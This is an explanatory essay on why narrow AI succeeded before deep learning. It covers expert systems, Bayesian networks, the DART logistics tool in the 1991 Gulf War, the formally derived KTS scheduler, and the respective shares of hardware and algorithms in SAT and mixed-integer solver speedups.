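# Why narrow AI succeeded before deep learning, and what AI safety research took from it

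## What was narrow AI, and how is its success usually explained?

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence built for one bounded task, such as playing chess or checking card payments for fraud, with no ability outside it. PROVERB, a crossword solver from 1999, shows how strong and how limited such a program can be. It did better than most people at crosswords, and it could answer the clue "Nice Story" with ETAGE, the French word for a floor of a building, without any record that Nice is a city in France. It found the answer because its database of old puzzles held the clue "Story in France" with that answer, and because clues of the form "Nice X" and "X in France" often share a solution.

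Until about 2012, nearly all the AI in practical use was narrow. Then deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, began to win the field's accuracy contests. By that time, the US military had used AI to plan transport, banks had used it to screen card payments, and doctors had used it to interpret tests. This history matters to AI safety researchers, who try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from pursuing unintended goals. Some of their methods look much like older work on narrow systems, but it is not obvious which ones came from it.

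The word "narrow" came into use late, as a criticism. In 1995 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson objected that the field was settling for measurable performance in particular applications. From about 2002, Ben Goertzel and others argued for a return to the original goal of versatile machines, which they called artificial general intelligence. The builders of the earlier programs mostly used other names for them, such as "expert system".

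### From expert systems to statistics

The first AI programs, in the 1950s and 1960s, used general problem-solving methods that tried combinations of steps until one worked. They solved toy problems, but the number of combinations grew so fast with problem size that no computer could try them all.

DENDRAL, which a Stanford team began in 1965, offered a way around this problem. It was designed to work out a molecule's structure from its chemical formula and its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments into which the molecule breaks. A naive program would generate every structure that fits the formula and compare each one's predicted spectrum with the real one, which is infeasible for all but small molecules. The team asked chemists how they did it and learned that they look for familiar patterns of peaks. One resulting rule detects a ketone group, a carbon and an oxygen atom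 with a combined mass of 28. If M is the mass of the whole molecule, the rule looks for two peaks, x₁ and x₂, with x₁ + x₂ = M + 28. It also requires high peaks at x₁ − 28 and x₂ − 28, and a high peak at x₁ or x₂ itself. The sum is M + 28 because the molecule can break on either side of the ketone group, so each of the two fragments includes the group and adding their masses counts it twice. Each rule of this kind ruled out many candidate structures before the search began.

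Expert systems generalised the idea. An expert system is a program that applies a store of specialist knowledge, usually if-then rules, to individual cases. Companies adopted them quickly, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Governments invested too. According to Richard Fikes and Tom Garvey's *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2020), the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, with $1 billion committed over a planned ten years. The initiative was meant to produce an assistant for pilots, a self-driving land vehicle and a battle management system for the Navy, with expert systems supplying the reasoning in all three.

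The rules had weaknesses that their inventors saw early. Fikes and Garvey quote Bruce Buchanan and Ted Shortliffe, two of the developers of the medical program MYCIN, who pointed out in 1984 that a program with only one kind of rule cannot distinguish a definition from a chance association or a rule of thumb. It handles "pyrite is a sulfide" and "this rock suggests ore nearby" in the same way. PROSPECTOR, a system for exploration geologists, partly solved this by storing the classification of minerals separately, so it didn't ask about sulfides if the geologist had already reported pyrites. Most systems remained brittle, meaning an unusual case could produce an absurd answer. They were also hard to update and could not learn.

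The AI industry collapsed in the late 1980s. In 1987 ordinary desktop computers overtook the expensive specialised machines that ran much AI software, and a hardware market worth half a billion dollars vanished almost at once. New managers at DARPA sharply cut AI funding in the Strategic Computing Initiative. By the end of 1993 more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been acquired.

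Research carried on with a different emphasis, and the treatment of uncertainty shows the change best. Experts' rules often yield conclusions that are only suggestive, so early systems attached numbers to them. MYCIN used "certainty factors" between −1 and 1. PROSPECTOR used a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (how often the evidence appears when the hypothesis is true ÷ how often it appears when it is false)

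Suppose ore lies under one site in a hundred, and a certain mineral turns up at 90% of sites with ore and 5% of sites without. The odds of ore start at 1 to 99. Finding the mineral multiplies them by 90/5, or 18, which gives 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. If a second mineral nearly always occurs with the first, multiplying by both ratios counts the same evidence twice. According to Fikes and Garvey, the early methods unpredictably gave inadequate and anomalous results in important situations.

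Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out in a 1988 book, dealt with this properly. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each variable is a node and arrows mark which variables depend directly on which. The designer, or a learning algorithm, supplies the probability of each variable given its "parents", the variables whose arrows point to it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then the product of these pieces:

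P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A program can use this to reason backwards, from symptoms to diseases or from minerals to ore, and the arrows keep it from counting shared evidence twice. Fikes and Garvey note that the prior probabilities it needs are often hard to estimate, and practitioners often fall back on a default such as treating all possibilities as equally likely.

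Speech recognition followed the same pattern. In the 1970s researchers tried many designs, often fragile and demonstrated on a few chosen examples. Hidden Markov models then became the dominant approach. These statistical models infer a hidden sequence, such as the words someone spoke, from an observed one, such as the sound. Researchers trained them on large collections of real speech, and the models' scores in blind tests rose steadily.

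### The usual explanation

Encyclopedias cover this recovery in a sentence or two. An earlier version of Wikipedia's article *Artificial intelligence* said that in the late 1990s and early 2000s AI came into use for logistics, data mining (finding useful patterns in large databases), medical diagnosis and other areas. It gave four causes: computers had become more powerful, researchers were concentrating on specific problems, AI had formed links with subjects such as statistics and economics, and the field had adopted mathematical methods and "scientific standards".

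Textbooks from the early 2000s gave much the same explanation but put more emphasis on method. According to these textbooks, AI researchers had stopped proposing brand new theories and started building on existing ones. They backed their claims with theorems or careful experiments, and they tested programs on real applications instead of toy examples. Shared collections of test data let research groups repeat one another's results. In 1998 the computer scientist David McAllester described the change as the end of a period of isolation, in which AI had treated much classical theory as obsolete. On this view, machine learning belonged with information theory, and search belonged with the older mathematics of optimisation and control.

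This explanation is plausible but rather loose. The editors gave no weights to their four causes, and some of the causes are hard to separate. When speech recognition researchers adopted hidden Markov models, they took on decades of mathematics from other fields, so the same event counts as both a new tie to another field and a commitment to mathematical methods. Nor was narrowness new in the 1990s. In the 1960s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had worked on very narrow problems called "microworlds", the most famous of which was a tabletop of toy blocks. Expert systems were narrow too, and their market collapsed, so a narrow problem may have been necessary for success but was not enough.

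Writers use the phrase "formal methods" for two different things. Some historians of AI apply it to hidden Markov models and Bayesian reasoning, meaning mathematical methods that use probability, statistics and optimisation as the basis of an AI system. In software engineering, the phrase means formal verification, which is proving by machine that a system meets a precisely stated specification. McAllester meant formal verification when he said that automated reasoning should not be cut off from formal methods.

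Using mathematical methods and proving a program correct give different assurances. A speech recogniser based on sound probability theory can still get words wrong, and its builders measure how many. A formally verified railway signalling program will never show green to two trains on a collision course if the specification and the model of the track are right. The usual explanation is that AI recovered because of mathematical methods. This doesn't imply that narrow AI succeeded because anyone had proved its programs correct, but a reader who confuses the two could easily think so.

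### When AI stops being called AI

Narrow AI's successes are hard to count because people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works reliably, a habit known as the AI effect. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence* gives the example of optical character recognition, the reading of printed text by machine, which became so routine that most people stopped thinking of it as AI. The article also cites a quip known as Tesler's theorem: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

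AI researchers contributed to this habit. After the collapse, many called their work informatics or computational intelligence, partly because they thought it was different from AI and partly because the new names helped them raise money. In Britain, where the government had cut off most AI research in the 1970s, the revived field was called "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" to save embarrassment. As late as 2005, the *New York Times* reported that software engineers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like dreamers.

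AI's successes are undercounted because systems that work stop being called AI, while notorious failures keep the label. Correcting for this can produce an overcount. Someone looking for unacknowledged AI might include a bank's statistical scoring method or a scheduling technique from operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocating resources), even though its inventors never thought of themselves as doing AI. Some philosophers also defend the relabelling, arguing that it can mark a real conceptual distinction rather than mere prejudice against machines.

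The term "expert system" mostly disappeared from the computer industry in the 1990s. One explanation is that expert systems failed to live up to the hype and companies moved on. The opposite explanation is that they succeeded so thoroughly that rule engines became an ordinary part of business software and no longer needed a special name. Since either could explain why the term disappeared, choosing between them requires tracing what happened to particular systems.

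### What counts as success

In these histories, "success" can mean accuracy in a test, routine use, money saved, or better outcomes for the people affected. A system can achieve one of these without the others.

Accuracy in a test is the easiest kind of success to show. In the 1990s, a vision system from Carnegie Mellon University steered a minivan for 98% of a 2,850-mile journey across the United States. A human drove the remaining 57 miles or so, mostly at exit ramps. The result was impressive, but not many people could use a car that needs a human to take over at exit ramps.

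Routine use means that people keep relying on a system after a trial or project ends. SID, a rule-based program from 1982, generated 93% of the logic gates in the processor of the VAX 9000, a large computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation. In many cases it produced better designs than the experts who had written its rules. But it was highly controversial among the engineers, who used it because they had little choice within the budget. The logic designers stopped using it when the project ended.

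Estimates of money saved are common. The best known is that XCON, which configured customers' computer orders at the same company, was saving $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company Du Pont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988, which saved an estimated $10 million a year. Such estimates depend on a guess about what the company would have spent without the systems.

A patient or a bank customer would care about whether the system led to better outcomes for them, which is the hardest kind of success to demonstrate. It requires comparing people whose cases went through the system with similar people whose cases did not. A finding that MYCIN chose treatments as well as some experts concerns its accuracy and doesn't establish whether any patient fared better.

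### What counts as influence

Claims that AI safety inherited something from narrow AI need the same sort of care. The evidence for such a claim can be of four grades, from strongest to weakest:

- Reuse of the same algorithm: later researchers run the earlier method, or a direct modification of it, and there is a traceable path from one to the other.
- Explicit citation: later authors name the earlier work as a source. A citation that specifies what they took is worth much more than a place in a long list of related work.
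- The same people: someone who worked on the earlier systems went on to do the later research, and may have brought ideas along.
- Mere resemblance: the two bodies of work look alike, and nothing else connects them.

The traceable path matters because people often independently invent the same thing. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, passes errors back through the layers to adjust the connections. Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho published it in 1969, and at least four different groups reinvented it in the mid-1980s, so having an identical algorithm didn't prove that a group had borrowed it.

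People can carry methods across fields, and sometimes the record is unusually clear. In a recollection that accompanies the article by Fikes and Garvey, David Israel describes how an AI group at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman approached him in 1978, when he was a philosophy professor who had never taken a computer science course. The group wanted him to give its language for representing knowledge the kind of exact semantics that logicians give to formal languages, and he stayed in AI for decades. Without such an account, the fact that the same person worked on two research projects shows only that one could have influenced the other, because researchers change their minds and some change fields to get away from their old methods.

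Resemblance is the weakest grade of evidence for influence, even when it is striking. In 1988 the computer scientist Richard Sutton published temporal difference learning, an algorithm that learns from the differences between its successive predictions. Neuroscientists found in 1997 that the brain's dopamine system follows a version of the same rule. This likeness alone can't show that Sutton got the rule from the study of animals. To find out whether he did, one has to look at what he read and cited.

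## Why did AI logistics planning pay off in the 1991 Gulf War?

The best-known example of narrow AI's success in logistics is DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. US military planners used it to plan the movement of troops and equipment after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, during the build-up of forces in Saudi Arabia (Operation Desert Shield) that preceded the fighting in early 1991 (Operation Desert Storm). DART made planning much faster, but most of the gain seems to have come from modern workstations, a database and a graphical interface rather than from AI techniques.

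### The planner's task

The US Transportation Command plans long-distance movements for all the armed services. Its plans are large databases in which each record describes one movement. Bates, Ellard and colleagues described these records in 1991 in *Using Spoken Language to Facilitate Military Transportation Planning*. They worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), which led DART's development. Each record covers the three legs of a unit's journey: from its origin to a port of embarkation, then to a port of debarkation, then to its destination. Either port may be an airfield. The record also gives the means of transport and five dates: when the unit is ready to load at its origin, when it can load at the first port, the earliest and latest dates it may arrive at the second port, and when it must reach its destination.

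Suppose an artillery unit can load at its home base on day 5 and at an American seaport on day 8. It must land in Saudi Arabia between day 28 and day 32, and be in position by day 35. If the voyage takes 22 days and a ship is free on day 8, the unit lands on time, on day 30. If no ship is free until day 12, it lands on day 34, two days late. The planner could find another ship, send some of the unit by air or use a different port, but each of these may take a ship, a plane or a berth away from another unit.

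A real plan had thousands of these records. BBN's development database held about 20,000 cargo movements and 9,000 unit movements. Planners usually wrote plans in advance for hypothetical operations, then adapted the closest one in a crisis. Creating or modifying a plan often took longer than the crisis it was meant for, according to *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992).

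### How DART worked

A planner first copied a plan from the military's mainframe system to a relational database on a workstation, sometimes using magnetic tape. A relational database stores information in linked tables, so a user can search for every record that meets some condition.

The planner then opened the plan editor, which could retrieve, for example, all the units due to sail from a certain port after a certain date. The planner built the request with a mouse, and DART translated it into SQL, the standard database query language. Some ready-made requests found records with common errors. The results appeared in a window like a spreadsheet, where coloured bars showed how many days each leg would take and whether it went by land, sea or air. The planner could change a group of records with one command, see the routes on a map, and undo recent changes.

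Next the planner specified how many ships and aircraft of each type were available, what they could carry, and whether the Suez and Panama canals were likely to be open. To simplify, the planner could treat several nearby ports as one.

A program called RAPIDSIM then simulated the plan and estimated when each movement would arrive. DART displayed the results as graphs and reports, including the build-up of arrivals over time and the workload at each port. In the example above, the planner would see the artillery unit landing on day 34, change its record or add a ship, and run the simulation again. RAPIDSIM worked on a copy of the plan, so a failed experiment didn't affect the original. Planners had to search for the best remedy themselves.

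DART reached its users quickly. According to BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), DARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory began a research programme on automated planning in January 1990, with DART as its first demonstration. The paper says the developers installed an initial version at the Transportation Command in mid-August, within about two weeks of the invasion, and soon turned to the needs of Desert Shield. According to Hedberg's *DART* (2002), they did 18 months of development in ten weeks and installed the system at the Transportation Command and the US European Command about halfway through the six months of Desert Shield. The first months of the build-up must therefore have relied mostly on older tools. BBN wrote only that DART helped to plan "portions" of the operation.

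### What DART saved

Two reports of the time saved come from DART's developers. Bates and colleagues, citing a personal communication from Edward Walker, reported that routine analysis of a plan had fallen from three days to one. They credited this to the workstation environment that the Transportation Command had installed to support DART. BBN repeated the figure six years later in nearly the same words, so the two reports probably count as one piece of evidence.

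The other, more dramatic figure comes from Berliner and colleagues, who wrote that planners had often waited days between running a simulation and being able to make changes based on its results, and now waited minutes. This is consistent with the first figure because a full analysis involves many runs, with a lot of thought in between. But Berliner and colleagues credited the improvement to "new systems" such as DART and JFAST, a separate program for analysing transport plans, and did not estimate how much each had contributed.

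DART's performance targets were to let planners refine a 30-day plan of about 7,000 movements within six hours in a crisis, and to let a crisis team analyse three courses of action within two hours. These were requirements for the system, so they don't show what planners achieved with it during the war.

There is better evidence that the military used DART routinely. After the war, the Transportation Command and other joint commands used it for exercises, special studies and crisis operations, and kept sending its developers requests for changes. Neither BBN nor its partners published a comparison with the older tools, so it is unknown whether DART got the troops there any sooner.

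### Did DART repay thirty years of AI research?

The most famous claim about DART is that it more than offset all the money DARPA had put into AI research in the previous 30 years. The US Department of Commerce wrote in its 1994 *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* that DART had "reportedly" done so, but gave no figures and did not name its source. The department also described DART as scheduling the transport of all US personnel and materials from Europe to Saudi Arabia, which goes well beyond the "portions" that BBN claimed.

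The claim became stronger as people repeated it. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cited the Commerce Department but left out the word "reportedly", and wrote that DART had repaid all of the US government's investment in AI, not just DARPA's. In the same year the computer scientist David Waltz wrote, in an essay also titled *Artificial intelligence*, that DARPA itself had reported the repayment. Hedberg later attributed the claim to Victor Reis, DARPA's director during the war, and added that the repayment had taken only a few months.

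Reis is the earliest named source for the claim that DART paid for 30 years of research, but there is no sign of a calculation behind it. In a 2007 interview about running DARPA, he talked at some length about the agency's work during the Gulf War, including an infrared beacon that stopped US forces from firing on their own vehicles. Asked what made him proudest, he mentioned simulation, high-performance computing and the agency's response to the war, and gave stealth aircraft and an airborne radar system as examples of technologies that had helped to win it. He did not mention DART in that answer. This is weak evidence against the claim. One might expect a director to remember a project with that return, but Reis could have forgotten it after 16 years.

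By the Commerce Department's figures, the Defense Department was spending about $125 million a year on AI research in the early 1990s. If DART had saved the entire cost of 200 planners for a year, at $100,000 each, the savings would have been $20 million, or less than two months of this spending. To repay three decades of spending on AI research, DART would also have had to save a great deal on transport itself, for example by letting the military charter fewer ships. That is possible, because moving an army across the world is so expensive that even a small percentage of the cost would be a lot of money. But any figure would rest on the same kind of guess as XCON's savings.

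Most of the people who repeated the claim had a reason to like it. The Commerce Department was warning that defence cuts threatened AI research, Tate was introducing a volume of papers from the programme that produced DART, and Waltz was arguing for federal research funding. The claim could be true, but nobody seems to have published the evidence for it, so it shouldn't count as a measured result.

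### How much of the credit belongs to AI?

Berliner and colleagues listed five major benefits of DART to planners:

- modern workstations, with much more processing power and storage
- an open architecture, to which developers could easily add related functions
- an easy graphical interface
- a set of integrated planning functions, which planners could run on their own machines or over a network
- a modern relational database

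Only the integrated planning functions sound like AI, and Berliner and colleagues wrote that these were "not new capabilities". Existing military systems already performed all of the major ones in some form. For instance, planners had previously relied mainly on four simulation models, including RAPIDSIM. Berliner and colleagues thought the main problem was that slow military procurement had kept planners from getting technology that businesses and universities already used.

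DART lacked the part that would most have resembled AI planning. The developers intended this part to take a short list of major forces and their deployment dates and construct the thousands of detailed movement records automatically. They had not added it by December 1992, almost two years after the war.

AI planning of this kind came in the programme's second demonstration, at US Central Command in early 1992. Its main component was SOCAP, an application of a planning program from the research institute SRI International. SOCAP started with a mission and worked out in increasing detail the military actions needed to achieve it, while tracking which actions depended on which. A second program expanded the result into movement records, and the transport simulation checked whether the forces could arrive in time. If they couldn't, the user could change the plan. This was much closer to what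 AI researchers meant by planning, but it came too late for the Gulf War.

Some AI researchers gave their field more credit. In *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems*, edited by Grosz and Davis (1994), a committee of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence wrote that AI research had made "major contributions" to DART. The committee referred to the "planning techniques used in DART" but did not name any. It was also advising DARPA (then called ARPA) on which AI research to fund. One of the agency's observers on the project was Steve Cross, who had written the 1990 proposal for the planning initiative.

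Waltz's essay suggests a better argument, which is that even the items on BBN's list that don't look like AI owe something to money spent on AI. According to Waltz, AI laboratories were the first to develop much of ordinary computing, including the graphical user interface and object-oriented programming. DART relied on both, and part of it was written in Lisp, the traditional programming language of AI research. This could help to justify the research budget, but it isn't evidence that AI planning techniques worked in the Gulf War. Graphical workstations were also on sale by 1990, so the military could have bought them for its planners without an AI programme.

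The AI programme did provide a team that was already working on the problem when the crisis began and was free to build a system in weeks and change it as users asked. That mattered, perhaps decisively, because the normal procurement process had failed for years to deliver the same technology. But this advantage came from people and organisation, so it is little evidence of how good the algorithms were.

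The military was also automating difficult parts of transport planning with methods developed outside AI. The Airlift Deployment Analysis System (ADANS), developed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, scheduled airlifts using methods from operations research. DART estimated whether a plan was feasible, while ADANS had to assign each load to a particular aircraft at a particular time. *Generic Tools for Transportation Planning and Scheduling* (Smith, Parra and Westfold, 1995) includes ADANS among the schedulers then in operation.

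Two causes in the usual explanation, more powerful computers and a focus on a specific problem, fit DART well. DART gives little support to the idea that new mathematical methods were responsible. Those methods appear in a scheduler that came out of the same research programme after the war.

### KTS, a scheduler derived from a specification

Smith and colleagues at the Kestrel Institute in California built KTS, the Kestrel Transportation Scheduler. They thought that few people understood the models inside the government's scheduling tools, and that users often distrusted the results for this reason. So they stated the scheduling problem in formal logic and derived the program from that statement. This is close to formal verification, except that the proof of correctness comes from deriving the program instead of checking a finished one.

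They began with a "domain theory", which defines movements, vehicles, trips and schedules, and gives laws for reasoning about them. Using these terms, they wrote a specification. It describes a function that takes a list of movements and a list of ships and aircraft, and returns a schedule that meets eleven conditions. For example, no vehicle may carry more than its capacity, a vehicle must have time to return before its next trip, and every movement must appear in the schedule. The condition for arriving on time is:

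start time ≤ due date − trip duration

One sample record is for two tons of cargo that must travel 5,340 nautical miles by air and arrive within 24 hours of becoming available. If the plane averages 450 knots, the flight takes almost 12 hours, so it must leave within about 12 hours of the cargo becoming available.

The representation of the schedule made a large difference. If a schedule is a collection of trips, a program must compare every pair of trips for the same vehicle to check that they don't clash. Ten trips make 45 pairs. If each vehicle instead has a list of its trips in time order, the program only needs to compare neighbouring trips, which takes nine comparisons. For a plan with over 15,000 movements, a straightforward formulation had more than 120 million constraints, and exploiting structure of this kind reduced the number to about 108,700.

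The developer then used a program called KIDS to turn the specification into code. The developer chose a general search method from a menu, and KIDS transformed the specification step by step without changing its meaning. The resulting scheduler worked with sets of possible schedules at once. It recorded the earliest and latest start time for each trip, split these sets into smaller ones, and discarded any that could not contain a valid schedule.

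The program used constraint propagation to discard sets of schedules early. This means working out what each constraint implies for the remaining choices, and repeating this until nothing changes. Suppose one plane needs 24 hours between the start of one trip and the start of the next. Trip A can start between hours 0 and 12, and trip B, which comes after it, must start by hour 30. Then B can't start before hour 24, and A must start by hour 6. Now suppose the plane must also make trip C after B, and C must start by hour 45. B would then have to start by hour 21, which is impossible. The program can therefore reject every schedule in which this plane makes these three trips in this order, without trying any combination of start times.

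General solvers use constraint propagation too, but they have to handle any problem that a user can state in the right form. KIDS generated propagation code specifically for transport scheduling. Smith and colleagues credited KTS's speed to this, reporting that it examined several hundred thousand sets of schedules a second, while some knowledge-based schedulers managed only a few. They gave these times for a plan with about 10,000 movements:

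| System | What it produces | Reported time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTS | Detailed schedule | 1 to 3 minutes | Kestrel's own runs |
| JFAST | Estimate of feasibility | About 2.5 hours | Second-hand |
| FLOGEN | Schedule | About 36 hours | Second-hand |
| ADANS | Schedule | About the same as FLOGEN | Second-hand |

Smith and colleagues had no access to JFAST or FLOGEN, so they took the times from another publication and from David Brown, a retired military planner who consulted for the research programme. They summarised KTS as about 25 times faster than JFAST and over 250 times faster than FLOGEN, but the times in the table imply at least 50 and 720. Their basic version of the problem left out aircrews, maintenance and loading times, which a scheduler in daily service may have to consider. KTS was probably much faster than its rivals, but the exact ratios are unreliable.

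A comparison they ran themselves is more reliable. On one test problem, KTS was about five times faster than PFE, a transport simulator that BBN and Carnegie Mellon University had written for the programme. KTS's ship schedule had only 14% as much delay as PFE's.

As with the railway signalling program, the proof shows only that the generated program meets its specification, which may omit constraints. Later proofs about neural networks have the same limit. Smith and colleagues expected users to notice missing constraints and developers to add them to the specification, then regenerate the program.

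They did this with KTS's successor, the In-Theater Airlift Scheduler (ITAS), for the US Pacific Air Forces in Hawaii, which had to schedule 26 C-130 cargo planes around the Pacific. Kestrel and BBN developed ITAS with the Air Forces' schedulers and installed versions there in August 1994, September 1994 and February 1995. By the third version, ITAS scheduled the planes, the aircrews and their working hours, the ground crews who unloaded the planes, and the parking space at airfields. It could also produce the flight orders, and it ran on an Apple laptop.

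According to BBN, ITAS let the schedulers do in minutes what had taken hours each day, and consider many more alternatives. This is again the developers' own account, and BBN described ITAS as an operational prototype that had performed successfully in military exercises in 1994 and 1995. That is good evidence that a scheduler derived from a formal specification could do useful work outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show how long the Pacific Air Forces kept using it. They were interested in the project partly because they wanted to capture what their skilled staff knew before those people retired or changed posts, which is also why many companies had bought expert systems in the 1980s.

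## How much of the progress came from faster computers?

DART owed much of its success to new workstations, and the usual explanation for narrow AI's success lists more powerful computers first. It is hard to tell how much hardware contributed to most narrow AI, because a new version of a system often came with a new machine, new data and new users. Solvers are an exception. These are general programs that search for values that satisfy a set of constraints, or for the best such values. A solver's input is a file containing the whole problem, so researchers can run an old solver on a new computer, or a new solver on an old one, and compare the results. For the two best-studied kinds of solver, better algorithms contributed about as much as faster hardware, and a large part of the gain needed both.

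### How a SAT solver works

SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes a logical formula true. Suppose an air force must decide which of three airfields, A, B and C, to open, under three conditions:

- A or B (it needs at least one of these two)
- not A, or C (planes using A have to refuel at C)
- not A, or not C (it has ground crew for only one of A and C)

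Each condition is called a clause, and the formula is true if every clause is true. Three variables have only 2³ = 8 combinations, so a person could check them all and find that opening B alone works, as does opening both B and C. But 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations, and no known method is fast on every formula.

According to Fichte, Hecher and Szeider's *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), the dominant method in the early 1990s combined backtracking search with constraint propagation, the technique that KTS used for transport schedules. On the airfield problem it works like this:

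1. The solver guesses a value, for example that A is true.
2. It looks for clauses that have only one way left to be true. The second clause now forces C to be true.
3. This makes the third clause false, so the guess has failed.
4. The solver undoes its steps back to the guess and makes A false instead. The first clause then forces B to be true, all three clauses hold, and C can take either value.

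Clause learning, which became dominant in the late 1990s, has the solver trace a contradiction back to the guesses that caused it. Here the third clause failed because A and C were both true, and C was true only because A was. The solver therefore adds the clause "not A" to the formula. The new clause follows from the second and third clauses, so it doesn't rule out any solutions.

This saves nothing in such a small formula. But suppose the three clauses belong to a much larger formula, and the solver guessed the values of 20 unrelated variables before trying A. Each time a simple backtracking solver revises one of those guesses, it may try A again and run into the same contradiction. In the worst case, this happens for all 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of guesses. A solver with clause learning runs into the contradiction only once, and it can also jump back past guesses that had nothing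 to do with the contradiction instead of undoing them one by one.

### The time-leap experiment

Fichte and colleagues compared old solvers on a 2019 computer with new solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor. They also ran the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas from the 2009 and 2012 SAT competitions. All six solvers used some form of clause learning.

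| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| *Average, old solvers* | | *53* | *80* |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| *Average, new solvers* | | *94* | *191* |

The new solvers on the old machine solved an average of 94 formulas, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the new machine. Both groups solved 124 if we count every formula that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

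The gains from the new machine and the new solvers also depended on each other. Changing only the machine raised the average number of formulas solved from 53 to 80, and changing only the solvers raised it to 94. If these gains of 27 and 41 simply added up, the new solvers on the new machine would have averaged 121, but they averaged 191. About half of the total gain of 138 therefore appeared only when both changed. Hardware's share of the gain depends on which solvers are used to measure it. The new machine added 27 formulas for the old solvers, or 20% of the total gain, and 97 for the new ones, or 70%.

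Part of this effect comes from counting the formulas solved within a time limit. Suppose a formula takes an old solver 15 hours on an old machine. Making either the solver or the machine ten times faster would cut this to 90 minutes, still over the 15-minute limit. Making both ten times faster would cut it to nine minutes. The formula therefore counts as solved only when both improve, even though neither improvement makes the other more effective.

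Some solvers also seem to suit particular machines. MapleSat19 solved the most formulas on the new machine but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware. Among the old solvers, siege solved 56 more formulas on the new machine than on the old one, while Grasp solved three more.

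Fichte and colleagues also tested a set of solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without special programming tricks. This comes closer to isolating the effect of clause learning. Knuth's basic backtracking solver handled six formulas on the old machine and four on the new one, while his clause-learning solver handled 31 and 98. Adding a program that simplified each formula first raised the backtracking solver's total on the new machine to 45, more than clause learning achieved on the old one.

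The result is best read as a rough draw, and Fichte and colleagues warned that it might not hold for other formulas or solvers. They had to pick formulas that were neither too hard for the old solvers nor too big for the old machine. BerkMin, a successful solver from the early 2000s, would not run on a modern system, which may have weakened the old solvers' side. The formulas were also newer than the old solvers, and developers had often used them for tuning, which probably helped the new solvers. The experiment allowed only solvers that do one thing at a time, so it did not measure what the 2019 machine could gain by running many calculations in parallel.

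### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming, a method from operations research, optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. It is used for tasks such as scheduling and production planning. Suppose a planner has to move 10,000 tons of cargo in as few ships as possible, and each ship carries 4,000 tons. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem much easier, and gets an answer of 2.5 ships. It can then branch, splitting the problem into a case with at most two ships, which is impossible, and a case with at least three, which gives the answer. Alternatively, it can add a cutting plane, a constraint that excludes fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. Here the constraint "at least three ships" gives the answer without branching. In real problems each branch can lead to many more, so good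 cutting planes can save a lot of search.

The mathematics of cutting planes became useful in practice only decades after it was developed. Grötschel and Nešetřil (2023), in *The Mathematics of László Lovász*, recount that Gomory invented an automatic way to generate cutting planes in 1958, but that computer implementations in the 1960s and 1970s had little practical success. Developers of commercial solvers returned to the theory in the 1990s. The version of the software that introduced cutting planes, along with various supporting features, was almost ten times faster than the version before it. Between 1990 and 2019, software improvements alone made the programs 3.5 million times faster.

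Mazumder and Radchenko (2016), in *The Discrete Dantzig Selector*, gave estimates for both causes. Better algorithms made solvers about 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, and better hardware made computers about 570,000 times faster between 1993 and 2015. The two factors multiply:

780,000 × 570,000 ≈ 445 billion

Mazumder and Radchenko round this to 450 billion. Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition, which makes it possible to compare the two contributions:

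log₁₀ 780,000 + log₁₀ 570,000 ≈ 5.89 + 5.76 = 11.65

On this scale, algorithms account for 51% of the speedup and hardware for 49%. Each doubled the speed 19 or 20 times.

The near-tie is less certain than it looks. For hardware, Mazumder and Radchenko cite a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which they consulted in 2013. Supercomputers get faster partly by adding more processors, and a solver on an office computer gains nothing from that. For algorithms, they cite an article from 2012, so neither source could have covered the whole period to 2015. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells solvers, designed and analysed a well-known 21-year benchmark and had an incentive to show a lot of progress. But the benchmark's time limit made the older solvers look better than they were, so it may have understated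 the progress.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured the effects of hardware and algorithms more directly. They compared solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer, and ran the same old program on an old and a new computer to isolate the effect of hardware. Hardware had become about 20 times faster and mixed-integer algorithms about 50 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 1,000 times. Algorithms contributed 57% of that speedup on a logarithmic scale. For linear programming, the easier problem without whole-number variables, algorithms had become nine times faster, so hardware contributed more than algorithms did.

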